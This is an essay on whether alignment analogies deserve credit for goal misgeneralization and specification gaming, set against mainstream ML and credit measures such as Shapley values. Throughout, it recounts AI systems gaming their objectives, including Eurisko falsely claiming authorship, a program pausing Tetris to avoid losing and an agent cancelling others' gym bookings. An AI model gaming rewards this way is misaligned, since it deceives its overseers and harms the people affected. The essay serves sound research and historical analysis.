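# How Much Credit Alignment Analogies Deserve for Findings Also Made in Mainstream Machine Learning

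## The question and the ideas in dispute

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Several of its central ideas began as analogies. Writers likened the training of an AI system to biological evolution, to stories in which a wish comes true too literally, and to performance measures that stop working once people aim at them. Researchers in mainstream machine learning described closely related failures, sometimes earlier and sometimes without having read the alignment work. Mainstream here means work that appears in the field's ordinary venues and is not motivated by the alignment of future AI systems. Because of this overlap, people disagree about how much credit the analogies deserve.

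One experiment illustrates the disagreement. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play a simple video game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. The program earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the program generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way.

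Some alignment researchers had expected a result like this for years because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans only by how well they passed on their genes, yet humans tend to care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. On this view, thinking about evolution led to the discovery made in the coin experiment. But a year earlier, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) had trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left. The network learned to go by position, and when the shapes moved, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. Given that result, the program that runs to the right looks like a known failure of generalization (carrying learned behaviour over to new conditions) under a new name.

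### Alignment research and its three analogies

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes the alignment problem as the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals consistent with human values or interests. It traces much of the research to a worry about large-scale harm from future systems with very general abilities.

The problem exists because engineers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. They choose an objective, a numerical score such as the points in a game or the share of photographs labelled correctly, and an algorithm adjusts the system until the score is high. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The score may fail to capture what the designers wanted, which is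 a problem of outer alignment, or the system may learn a goal that differs from the score, which is a problem of inner alignment.

The analogy with evolution concerns inner alignment. Natural selection stands for the training algorithm, genetic fitness for the score, and the human brain for the trained system. A person who decides not to have children may pursue human goals capably while doing badly on genetic fitness. Alignment researchers concluded that training can produce a system that is highly capable but aimed at the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues put this idea into machine learning terms with an imaginary maze. If every door in the training mazes is red, a program rewarded for reaching doors may learn to reach red things, and in a maze with blue doors it will skilfully seek out red objects that are not doors. The coin example is closely related.

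Langosco and colleagues date public discussion of the analogy with evolution to at least 2016, in writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early alignment researchers. They also note that Singh and colleagues had made the same comparison outside alignment in 2010, in work on reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues drew a more optimistic lesson from it, that a learner with limited experience often does better on the true reward when its designers reward a proxy instead.

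Stories about wishes relate to outer alignment, where the matching idea is specification gaming. In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone whose mother is inside a burning building has a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. The user asks for the mother to be far from the centre of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user then rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each patch leaves other disastrous outcomes possible, because a short description omits most of what the wisher cares about. *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also cites a computer scientist who likened specification problems to King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the genie in the lamp.

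Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A measure usually tracks what people care about in ordinary cases, but strong pressure on the measure picks out the unusual cases where it doesn't. Applied to AI, the adage suggests that a stand-in score becomes less trustworthy the harder a system pursues it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) starts from the adage and measures reward overoptimization.

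Two further ideas in the dispute, shortcut learning and underspecification, were set out mainly in mainstream machine learning. Neither Geirhos and colleagues nor D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start from evolution, wishes or Goodhart's law. Mainstream researchers also used analogies, though. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but turned out to be smelling the paint.

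### Five failures and how they overlap

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective in a way the objective's designer did not intend. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give the example of a student who gets good homework marks by copying another student's answers.

Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns a rule that works on test data from the same source as its training data but fails when conditions change. For example, some image classifiers recognise cows by the grass around them, so they do well on pictures taken in the countryside but miss a cow on a beach.

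A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models with equal test scores but different behaviour in use. Similarly, two learner drivers can pass a driving test with the same marks but handle their first icy road quite differently, because the test didn't include icy roads.

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. A commuter makes this kind of mistake when they set out to visit a friend on a Saturday but drive faultlessly to the office instead.

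Reward overoptimization means optimizing a stand-in score so far that the true objective gets worse. The usual stand-in is a reward model, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train another model. Similarly, practicing on old exam papers helps a pupil at first, but too much of it crowds out learning the subject.

These definitions overlap heavily, which is a large part of why credit is hard to assign. The coin-seeking program learned a rule that held in every training level and broke when the coin moved, so it fits the definition of shortcut learning. The training levels also gave no grounds for preferring "reach the coin" to "run to the right", and Langosco and colleagues call their setup underspecified. Goal misgeneralization applies more narrowly, to programs that, like this one, fail while still acting competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin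 Shah and colleagues, therefore presents it as a specific form of robustness failure.

A system's score distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case of specification gaming in which designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned an excellent score by flipping the red block over. The program that ran past the coin, a case of goal misgeneralization, scored badly although nothing was wrong with its reward.

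The boundaries of shortcut learning are less clear. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes ordinary tests but fails on different data. They also treat reward hacking as a kind of shortcut and mention an algorithm that paused a game of Tetris to avoid losing. That example does not fit their definition well, because the algorithm misbehaved without any change of conditions.

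Underspecification, a property of the training process, can cause shortcuts, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that some shortcuts have another cause. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had left around lesions they judged cancerous. Those marks helped predict cancer in the training data, so any model with the best possible test score had to use them. With underspecification, by contrast, models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training pass the same tests and then fail in different ways.

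Reward overoptimization is close to specification gaming with a trained model as the objective, and Krakovna and colleagues list learned reward models among the things that agents exploit. Goodhart's law highlights the importance of how much the objective is optimized. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, performance on the true objective improved at first as optimization continued, then declined.

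### Why the credit matters

The most practical reason the question matters is money. The coin experiment had support from the AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field, and from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment work. A funder wants to know whether its grant paid for something that mainstream researchers would not have produced at about the same time anyway. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in a 2024 post on *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* that a discovery probably made little difference if someone else would have made it shortly afterwards. There are several ways to measure that difference, and they can give different results. If the analogies mostly renamed known failures, a funder might do better to pay for ordinary research on robustness. If they pointed to failures that nobody else was looking for, that is a case for paying people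 to think about systems that do not exist yet.

Writers also keep using the old analogies to introduce new proposals. *AIs as Modern Genies*, a September 2026 essay by Schneier and Raghavan, uses the genie to describe AI agents that complete their tasks in ways nobody wanted, such as one that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. It proposes a "genie coefficient", a measure of how far an agent's actions drift from what the person meant. Whether that deserves a year of a research team's time depends partly on what earlier analogies produced. The proposal looks promising if they led to measurements that nobody else was making, but if they mostly produced new words, the team should search the existing literature first.

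Credit also matters for historical accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues write that shortcut learning "is not a novel phenomenon" and list older names for it, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Someone who learned the subject only from alignment writing could easily conclude that nobody had noticed these failures before. Alignment researchers also made a contribution that a reader of only mainstream papers could miss: in Langosco and colleagues' judgement, they were perhaps the first to explicitly distinguish competent failures from incompetent ones.

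### Suggesting research and supplying evidence

The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream may deserve some credit for the chemistry, but it isn't evidence that benzene is a ring. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene and its compounds behave. An analogy in alignment can likewise earn credit by leading someone to run an experiment, even if it doesn't support any conclusion about AI. It can serve as evidence only if the two things compared are alike in the respects that produce the outcome.

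In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and add that they do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny. Natural selection selected for one thing and produced human minds that pursue others, so this outcome is possible. The human case does not establish how often training neural networks has the same result, because that training differs from natural selection in many ways.

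The analogy matches the later experiments only loosely. The early discussions focused on trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate this. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an objection from within alignment, argues that the word "misgeneralization" does not fit the evolutionary story at all, because a primate that invents condoms never really had a concept of genetic fitness to misapply. So even if thinking about evolution led directly to the coin experiment, the result does not confirm everything that people have inferred from evolution, least of all that advanced AI systems will acquire dangerous goals.

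Readers have also taken more from the wish stories than their author intended. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were presenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the example was not literally about AI and that its point was the complexity of those values, which bears on what one would have to get a machine to want. The story makes that point vivid, but researchers have to find out by other means how a particular trained system will behave.

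Ngo and colleagues concede that most earlier arguments for large-scale risk from misaligned AI used abstract concepts with little grounding in modern machine learning. But they defend analysing failures that nobody has yet cleanly observed or formalized, because neural networks are hard to inspect, new behaviour can appear with little warning, and fast progress leaves less time to respond. These are good reasons to use analogies when choosing what to investigate, but not to give the analogies extra weight once the investigation has results.

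### The range of answers

Some people think the analogies started research on the subject. They can cite Langosco and colleagues, who wrote that no previous academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization, and that research on generalization had largely failed to distinguish a capable agent with the wrong goal from an agent that simply stops working. They can grant that the component ideas were already in the literature, but reply that researchers had little reason to combine them until they began to worry about competent systems in particular.

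Others hold that alignment researchers relabelled what machine learning researchers already knew. They can point out that the researchers who defined goal misgeneralization class it as a failure of generalization, that Geirhos and colleagues had already grouped reward hacking and misclassified photographs together, and that the comparison with evolution had appeared in reinforcement learning by 2010.

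Many positions lie between these. The analogies may have brought some findings forward by a few years, or clarified a distinction that mainstream researchers had left vague. They may also have made a familiar problem seem worth measuring. Gao and colleagues describe overoptimization as "frequently observed, but not carefully measured" before their work. The answer may also differ from case to case. The comparison with evolution could deserve much of the credit for goal misgeneralization while the stories about wishes deserve little for specification gaming, or the other way round.

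## Deciding what to credit and how to measure it

Before settling any of these cases, a person has to choose which part of the finding is in dispute and what it means to deserve credit for it. Two people who agree on every date and citation can still disagree about credit because they made these choices differently.

### Six parts of a finding

Most findings have several parts, and different people can supply them in different years, even though the word "discovery" suggests a single event. The program that ran past the coin is an example.

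- The phenomenon is a learned rule that fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues had already produced it with their stars and moons, and others had done so before them.
- Alignment researchers supplied the name, goal misgeneralization.
- The conceptual distinction separates a system that breaks down from one that competently pursues the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues had come close to it with their maze of red doors.
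- A formal definition states the distinction exactly enough for two people with different intuitions to sort new cases in the same way. Langosco and colleagues offered one alongside their results.
- The experiment is the coin test itself.
- One remedy would be to put the coin in different places during training. Varying the training data is an old practice in machine learning, so nobody needed the analogy with evolution to think of it.

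Who discovered goal misgeneralization therefore depends on which part of the discovery is meant. Someone asking about the phenomenon should look to mainstream machine learning and earlier work, while alignment research has a reasonable claim to the distinction. Each side will be tempted to pick the part its own people supplied, so it is safer to choose the part before looking up the dates, and for a reason that doesn't depend on them. A company that wants its robots to work probably cares most about the remedy. A funder deciding whether to pay people to think about future systems has more reason to ask about the distinction, since thinking alone can produce one.

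The value of each part also varies from case to case. A name is valuable if it helps people who were working separately find one another's papers, but harmful if it only makes the older papers harder to find. An experiment adds little when everyone already expected the result, and a great deal when half the field would have predicted a different one.

### Priority and the but-for test

Scientists traditionally give all the credit for a finding to whoever reached it first. This rule has the advantage of being easy to check, because it depends only on dates, but it can reward work that changed nothing. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when other researchers arrived at the same results. Mendel has priority, yet genetics might have developed much as it did without him. If no machine learning researcher read an early alignment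 essay about wishes, that essay would be in the same position.

The but-for test measures the difference that a contribution made. Its name comes from law, where a court may ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. As a formula:

but-for credit = (value of what happened) − (value of what would have happened without the contribution)

The hard part is imagining the world without the contribution. *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses the astronomer Arthur Eddington, whose observations during the solar eclipse of 1919 confirmed Einstein's prediction that gravity bends light by a particular amount. Eddington was a Quaker who hoped to reconcile British and German scientists after the First World War, which gave him an unusual reason to take up Einstein's theory. We can ask whether anyone would have made the observation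 in 1919 if Eddington had not been a Quaker, but the answer depends on whether he has another religion in the imagined world or has lost his faith in humanity.

Philosophers have proposed rules for this. David Lewis suggested making the smallest change that removes the thing in question. James Woodward suggested a "surgical" change, one that alters that thing and has no separate effect on the outcome. *Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* prefers Woodward's rule and uses a barometer to show why. A drop in air pressure lowers the reading and also brings a storm. Testing whether the barometer itself affects the weather therefore requires lowering the reading some other way, such as pushing the needle down with a finger, which brings no storm.

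It is easy to make a similar mistake about alignment by removing more than the analogy with evolution. A world in which nobody worried about advanced AI would also lack the AI Safety Camp, the grants and probably most of the people who ran the coin experiment, so we learn very little about the analogy from the experiment's absence there. A better test keeps the people, their worries and their money, and removes only the analogy. We could then ask whether they would have reached the same idea by another route, perhaps from the stories about wishes. Removing all alignment research is also a legitimate test, but it measures the credit due to the field.

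### Acceleration

Most findings would have been made eventually, so a contributor usually changes only the date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues this in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarizes the argument as saying that a discovery makes information arrive earlier. Bostrom holds that the discovery is worth only as much as having the information during the years gained. He repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, proves that the winner was able to do something important and didn't. He allows that a small gain in time can matter a great deal, mainly when people use the result at once or when urgent further work depends on it.

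The simplest formula is:

acceleration credit = (years brought forward) × (value per year of having the finding)

This applies the but-for test to a finding that would have come anyway. Wentworth makes the same calculation informally when he discounts discoveries that someone else would soon have made.

The formula treats every year as equally valuable, which is seldom true. Knowing about goal misgeneralization was presumably worth less when few people used AI agents than it is now that many do. If even a rough guess at how the value changes is possible, the estimate should add up the value of each year in the gap. The total also depends on what was holding up later findings. If they all required this one, getting it a year earlier brings them all forward a year, and the total may be far larger than the finding's own usefulness would suggest. If they were held up by something else, such as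 the price of computers, the early finding may go unused, in which case the acceleration is worth almost nothing. Both situations are common, so an acceleration figure should always come with an account of what the finding was used for in the meantime.

### When either of two causes was enough

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, and if either had not done so, the world would still have got it from the other. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, points out that the but-for test therefore gives each of them zero credit, even though calculus is valuable and nobody else invented it. The same problem applies to blame. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of a language model and the first copy to appear does all the damage, so any one of the ten can truthfully claim to have made no difference.

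Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a standard example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. Lewis, who in 1973 analysed causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause, thought people had no firm common-sense intuitions about such cases, so a theory of causation could go either way. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive test in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). Roughly, one event counts as a cause of another if the second would depend on the first under some suitable change to the other circumstances. The fire would depend on the first arsonist's match if the second arsonist had not dropped one, so the first arsonist is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Halpern and Pearl add further conditions to exclude events that played no real part in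 the outcome.

That preserves the intuition that both arsonists burned the forest, but it doesn't determine how much of the fire to attribute to each. One could decline to divide it. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses Derek Parfit's view that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because of what it does together with other acts. Applied to credit, this means crediting Newton and Leibniz jointly with calculus, without working out each one's share. That may be the best answer for a history book, but it doesn't help someone who has to split a prize.

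### The Shapley value and a worked example

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed a way to split it in 1953. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and write down how much value each adds on arrival. Do this for every possible order of arrival, then take each contributor's average. For any number of contributors, the formula is:

Shapley credit of i = sum over all S of [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

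Here n is the number of contributors, S is any group of them (possibly empty) that leaves out i, s is the number of people in S, and v(S) is the value S would have produced without the others. The exclamation marks are factorials, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For example, suppose a finding is worth 1 unit for each year people have it before year 10. An alignment group, A, working alone would find it in year 2, which leaves eight years of use and a value of 8. A mainstream group, M, working alone would find it in year 4, for a value of 6. If both groups work on it, it is still found in year 2 and is worth 8.

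Under priority, A gets all 8 units. Under the but-for test, A gets 8 − 6 = 2 units, because the finding would have had to wait for M without A, and M gets 8 − 8 = 0. Measuring acceleration also gives A 2 units, for two years at 1 unit a year. The but-for credits add up to 2, so that test leaves 6 of the 8 units unassigned.

The Shapley value averages what each contributor adds over the two possible orders of arrival. If A arrives first, A adds 8 and M adds nothing. If M arrives first, M adds 6 and A adds the remaining 2. So A's average is (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 and M's is (0 + 6) / 2 = 3, which sum to the total of 8. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) gives a shortcut for two contributors, in which each keeps what they could have produced alone and they share equally whatever they gain by being together. Here they lose 6, because together they produce 8 instead of 8 + 6 = 14. Each takes half the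 loss, which again leaves A with 8 − 3 = 5 and M with 6 − 3 = 3.

The finding arrives in year 2 and is worth 8 in every row of this table, but the credit changes depending on what each group could have done alone.

| A alone would find it in | M alone would find it in | But-for credit of A and M | Shapley credit of A and M |
|---|---|---|---|
| year 2 | year 4 | 2 and 0 | 5 and 3 |
| year 2 | year 2 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 |
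| year 2 | never | 8 and 0 | 8 and 0 |
| never | never | 8 and 8 | 4 and 4 |

The second row is the case of Newton and Leibniz. In the bottom row, each group needs the other, as when one has the idea and the other has the only suitable laboratory. Each group then gets full but-for credit, so the credits add up to twice the value of the finding. A historian could not tell which row a case belongs in from the date of the discovery alone. Both formulas still require evidence about what each group would have done without the other.

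### Deciding what to fund next

The argument over these two measures has been liveliest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Sempere argues that people who each try to maximize their but-for credit can do less good in total. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. One large project needs both donations and produces 15 units of value, while two smaller projects need one donation each and produce 10 units each. If both choose the large project, each can claim a but-for credit of 15, more than the 10 they could claim for a small project. But together they produce only 15 units, when funding both small projects would have produced 20. The Shapley value of a donation to the large project is only 7.5, so donors who followed that measure would choose the small projects.

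But if Bob has already paid for his half of the large project, Alice can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by going elsewhere. If she still compared 7.5 with 10, she would go elsewhere and add 5 fewer units. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection in reply to Sempere, and proposed applying the Shapley value only where other people's decisions are still open. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a later defence of the Shapley value, accepts that condition. When only Alice still has a decision to make, the two measures agree anyway.

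The same post applies the problem to the Covid-19 vaccines from AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna. In hindsight each made little difference, because two other good vaccines were available, but nobody knew beforehand that they would be. If each team had an independent 50% chance of success, a given team had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Crediting each team with 12.5% of a vaccine's value gives a total of 37.5%, although the chance that at least one would succeed was 87.5%. The post's author considers this incoherent, since funders who used the lower figure might refuse to back any of the teams. The Shapley value gives each team a third of 87.5%, or about 29%.

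A critic in the comments replied that 12.5% is exactly right for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. To show that the Shapley value can mislead too, the critic supposed that success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2. The total expected net value is then 2 with one or two attempts, but 1 with three. Each of three teams would still have a positive Shapley value, so all three would take part and waste money. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, answered that a positive value only shows that an attempt is better than doing nothing, and that teams should compare it with other uses of the money. That is fair, but the waste is directly visible with the but-for test, because the third attempt adds 1 in expected value and costs 2.

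The critics seem to be right about most decisions on research funding. A foundation considering a grant to an alignment group can usually assume that mainstream laboratories will carry on with their own plans, and it needs to know what its grant would add. It should use expected values, since it can't know in advance who will succeed. However, the estimate depends on a guess about what others will do, and grant applicants have an obvious interest in guessing that others will do nothing. A foundation large enough to influence what others fund also can't treat their plans as fixed. If two large funders each hold back because they expect the other to pay, the work goes unfunded, so they would do better to talk to each other than to rely on either formula.

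### Sharing credit after the fact

The but-for test is a poor way to divide credit for finished work because the shares it assigns may not add up to the total, as Shapley values always do. Sempere adds that the Shapley value treats equal contributors equally, gives nothing to someone who would have added nothing to any combination of contributors, and doesn't reward people for waiting until others have committed. Its main attraction is that it is the only measure that satisfies a short list of such conditions.

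Awkwardly, it also gives M 3 units in the worked example for a discovery that M did not make first and that would have arrived in year 2 without M. M gets this credit for having been able to make the discovery. People who think credit belongs to those who did the work will find this strange, and priority suits them better, but those who want to know how much the world depended on A will think it reasonable that a capable rival reduces A's share.

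The shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. Sempere imagines an Indian state government that vaccinates three million people, and a charity whose reminders bring in another half a million. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000, though nobody has acted differently. Splitting M also lowers A's credit. If two mainstream laboratories could each have made the finding in year 4, A's credit falls from 5 to 4, and with nine it falls to 2.6. As the number grows, A's share approaches 2, its but-for credit. It isn't obvious whether mainstream machine learning should count as one contributor or several hundred, and much of A's credit depends on that choice.

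Effort doesn't affect the Shapley value either. In Sempere's second essay, a project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. In one case, Peter Parasite hears of it and telephones Anna Altruist, who supplies everything. In another, Pamela Philanthropist telephones Anna but pays half the money and does half the work. Sempere thinks a good measure should give Pamela more credit than Peter, but the Shapley value doesn't. An essay that prompts an experiment can resemble Peter's telephone call. If the experiment needed both the essay and the experimenters, each gets half the credit under the Shapley value, even if the essay took an afternoon and the experiment took a year.

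Côté and Steuwer (2022) raise a more practical objection in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*. They accept that the Shapley value can work in principle for benefits that arrive in large lumps, but argue that it needs far more information than anyone has. Ten contributors can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the empty combination, and only one of these has actually happened. Anyone calculating the Shapley value has to make up the other 1,023 values or find a defensible way to simplify them.

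It makes sense to give a range, since several measures are defensible. In *Causal Attribution Bounds*, Weitze (2025) observes that researchers don't agree on what quantity they mean when they ask how much each cause contributed to a joint effect, so their methods contradict one another. In the worked example, the two groups overlap by 6 units. If A is credited with the whole overlap, A gets 8 and M gets 0, the same as under priority. If M is credited with all of it, A gets 2 and M gets 6. Any division of the overlap therefore gives A between 2 and 8, and the Shapley value is the midpoint. A deserves at least a quarter of the credit however the overlap is divided, but whether A deserves "most of the credit" depends on the division.

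Analogies raise a further difficulty because they are not people. Sempere recalls the apple that supposedly fell on Newton and wishes for a measure that didn't require him to decide whether the apple counts as a contributor. The Shapley value requires that decision. Suppose that group A could not have made the finding at all without the analogy with evolution, and that M is as before. If the analogy counts as a separate contributor, it gets 2 units, the researchers in A get 2, and M gets 4. The alignment side's total falls from 5 units to 4 only because the analogy was counted separately. The but-for test avoids this problem by removing the analogy and leaving everything else unchanged. The finding then arrives in year 4 instead of year 2, a loss of 2 units however many contributors there are.

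## Searching for earlier discoveries: specification gaming

Every way of assigning credit depends on knowing who found what, and when. Researchers ran into specification gaming for decades before they had this name for it, so searching for the term misses most of the people who observed it.

### A search procedure

A more reliable search has four steps.

1. Describe what happens in plain words, without the modern name. For specification gaming: people choose a measure of success, a system does well on that measure, and the people still don't get what they wanted.
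2. List the words that others might have used. Researchers who breed programs by simulated evolution write of misspecified fitness functions. Reinforcement learning researchers write of badly shaped rewards, or of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. Management scholars write of perverse incentives, and programmers may just call it a bug.
3. Search neighbouring fields where the same thing could have happened, including informal sources such as talks and class projects.
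4. Record separately when someone first observed it and when someone first stated it as a general problem.

The two dates in the last step can be far apart, and either can come first. Someone who sees one case and patches it has made an observation, whereas a general statement lets other people anticipate the behavior of systems they haven't built yet.

The description in the first step should be neither too broad nor too narrow, because its breadth determines how far back the history goes. The one above also fits King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat, so it would date the discovery to antiquity. The history below starts in 1960 if the system has to be a machine, and in about 1998 if it has to be a reinforcement learning agent. Any of these could be reasonable, but as with the parts of a finding, the choice should come before the search.

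### Warnings from Wiener and Minsky

The mathematician Norbert Wiener stated the problem for machines in general more than twenty years before the oldest example in today's catalogues. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, discussed checkers programs that improved with practice until they could beat their programmers. He thought armies might train learning machines on war games, and that if the rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because the bottles pile up unsold.

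Wiener then discussed stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son at work. Wiener advised people to make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar comparison in the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (Minsky, 1984). He predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step and would instead describe what they wanted, leaving large programs to write the code. He warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they risk finding out too late that it misunderstood their goals. His examples were Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and *The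 Monkey's Paw*. He also doubted that people have clear wishes to pass on, and suggested that it would be sensible to first ask a genie what one wants most.

Alignment researchers therefore didn't invent the analogy with wishes. Wiener used it 47 years before Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building, and Minsky's remark about the genie comes close to Yudkowsky's point that a short request leaves out most of what the wisher cares about. It's unclear whether Wiener's own idea came from the stories, since he mentions them only after working out the war-game case from the way game-playing programs learn.

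Management research had a general statement of the problem by 1975. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, by Steven Kerr, collected cases in which organizations rewarded one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward published research. Kerr's cases differ from Wiener's in that the people being rewarded know what the organization wants, as the professors know that the university would like them to teach better.

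### Observations and early remedies

The oldest machine examples in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the list Krakovna started in 2018, involve Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko. According to sources from 1983 and 1984, Eurisko won a fleet-building game two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for example by spending its whole budget on a huge number of motionless, defenceless ships. It also gained points by falsely listing itself as the author of valuable items.

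Simulated evolution produced many more cases. The best source is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of blocks and scored each one on its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures that scored well were tall and rigid and fell over, some turning a somersault to keep going. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed.

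Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping. He first scored them on the height of their centre of gravity, and some of the winners were motionless towers. He then scored them on how high the block that had started lowest rose from the ground, and got creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which flipped upside down without jumping. The list dates this work to 2008. In 2017 the robot arm that was supposed to stack Lego bricks flipped the red one over instead, for nearly the same reason. Krcah's mistake was in print by then, but a robotics team had no obvious place to look it up.

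Lehman and colleagues explain why so few of these stories reached other fields. Researchers fixed the loophole and went on with the experiment they had planned. Surprise seemed too subjective for a scientific paper, and journals expect authors to report the final, successful run. So experienced researchers all knew about the phenomenon, but it was "nowhere to be found in the academic literature". The contributors' surprise also suggests that Wiener's warning had little influence on their expectations.

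Some mainstream researchers did draw general lessons, though. In 1997 Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared suspiciously fast. They applied so much force that the number was too large for the simulator to store, and it recorded the force as zero. Feldt then proposed using simulated evolution to find software bugs deliberately, and others later recognized this as important early work in a new branch of software engineering.

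Reinforcement learning researchers found a more exact remedy for one kind of failure. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it extra reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Adding rewards along the way like this is called reward shaping. The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which extra rewards are safe. A designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays this bonus for moving from s to the next situation s′:

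bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Adding up the bonuses over an endless run cancels all the intermediate terms and leaves only −Φ(starting point). This total is the same for every way of behaving, so the bonus can't change which behaviour is best.

For the bicycle, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in metres, and ignore γ for simplicity. A loop that goes 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 − 10 = 0. With Randløv and Alstrøm's bonus it earned 10 on every lap. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that a bonus of any other form can change the best behaviour in some environment. Their theorem protects the designer's main reward but doesn't help if that reward is wrong, as when Sims rewarded speed but wanted walking.

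More cases followed. In 2013 Tom Murphy described PlayFun, the program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. In another video game, Bubble Bobble, it let its character die because the character would reappear somewhere more useful.

### What alignment research added from 2016

By 2016 the observations were at least three decades old, and the general warning was older. Amodei, Olah and colleagues made them a research topic for machine learning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They defined reward hacking as finding an easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They acknowledged earlier cases, including a circuit that was meant to keep time but instead picked up radio signals from a nearby computer.

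Amodei and colleagues argued mainly against treating each case as one designer's mistake, and proposed six general causes. One is that an agent often sees only part of what it is supposed to achieve, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes. Another is that complicated systems contain more bugs to exploit. A score can also reinforce itself, as when a website shows popular advertisements in larger type and so makes them more popular. Goodhart's law is another cause. They also suggested ten possible remedies, such as capping the reward, combining several rewards, and setting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that alert the designers when an agent exploits them. They wrote that most work on the problem so far had been theoretical, and called for experiments.

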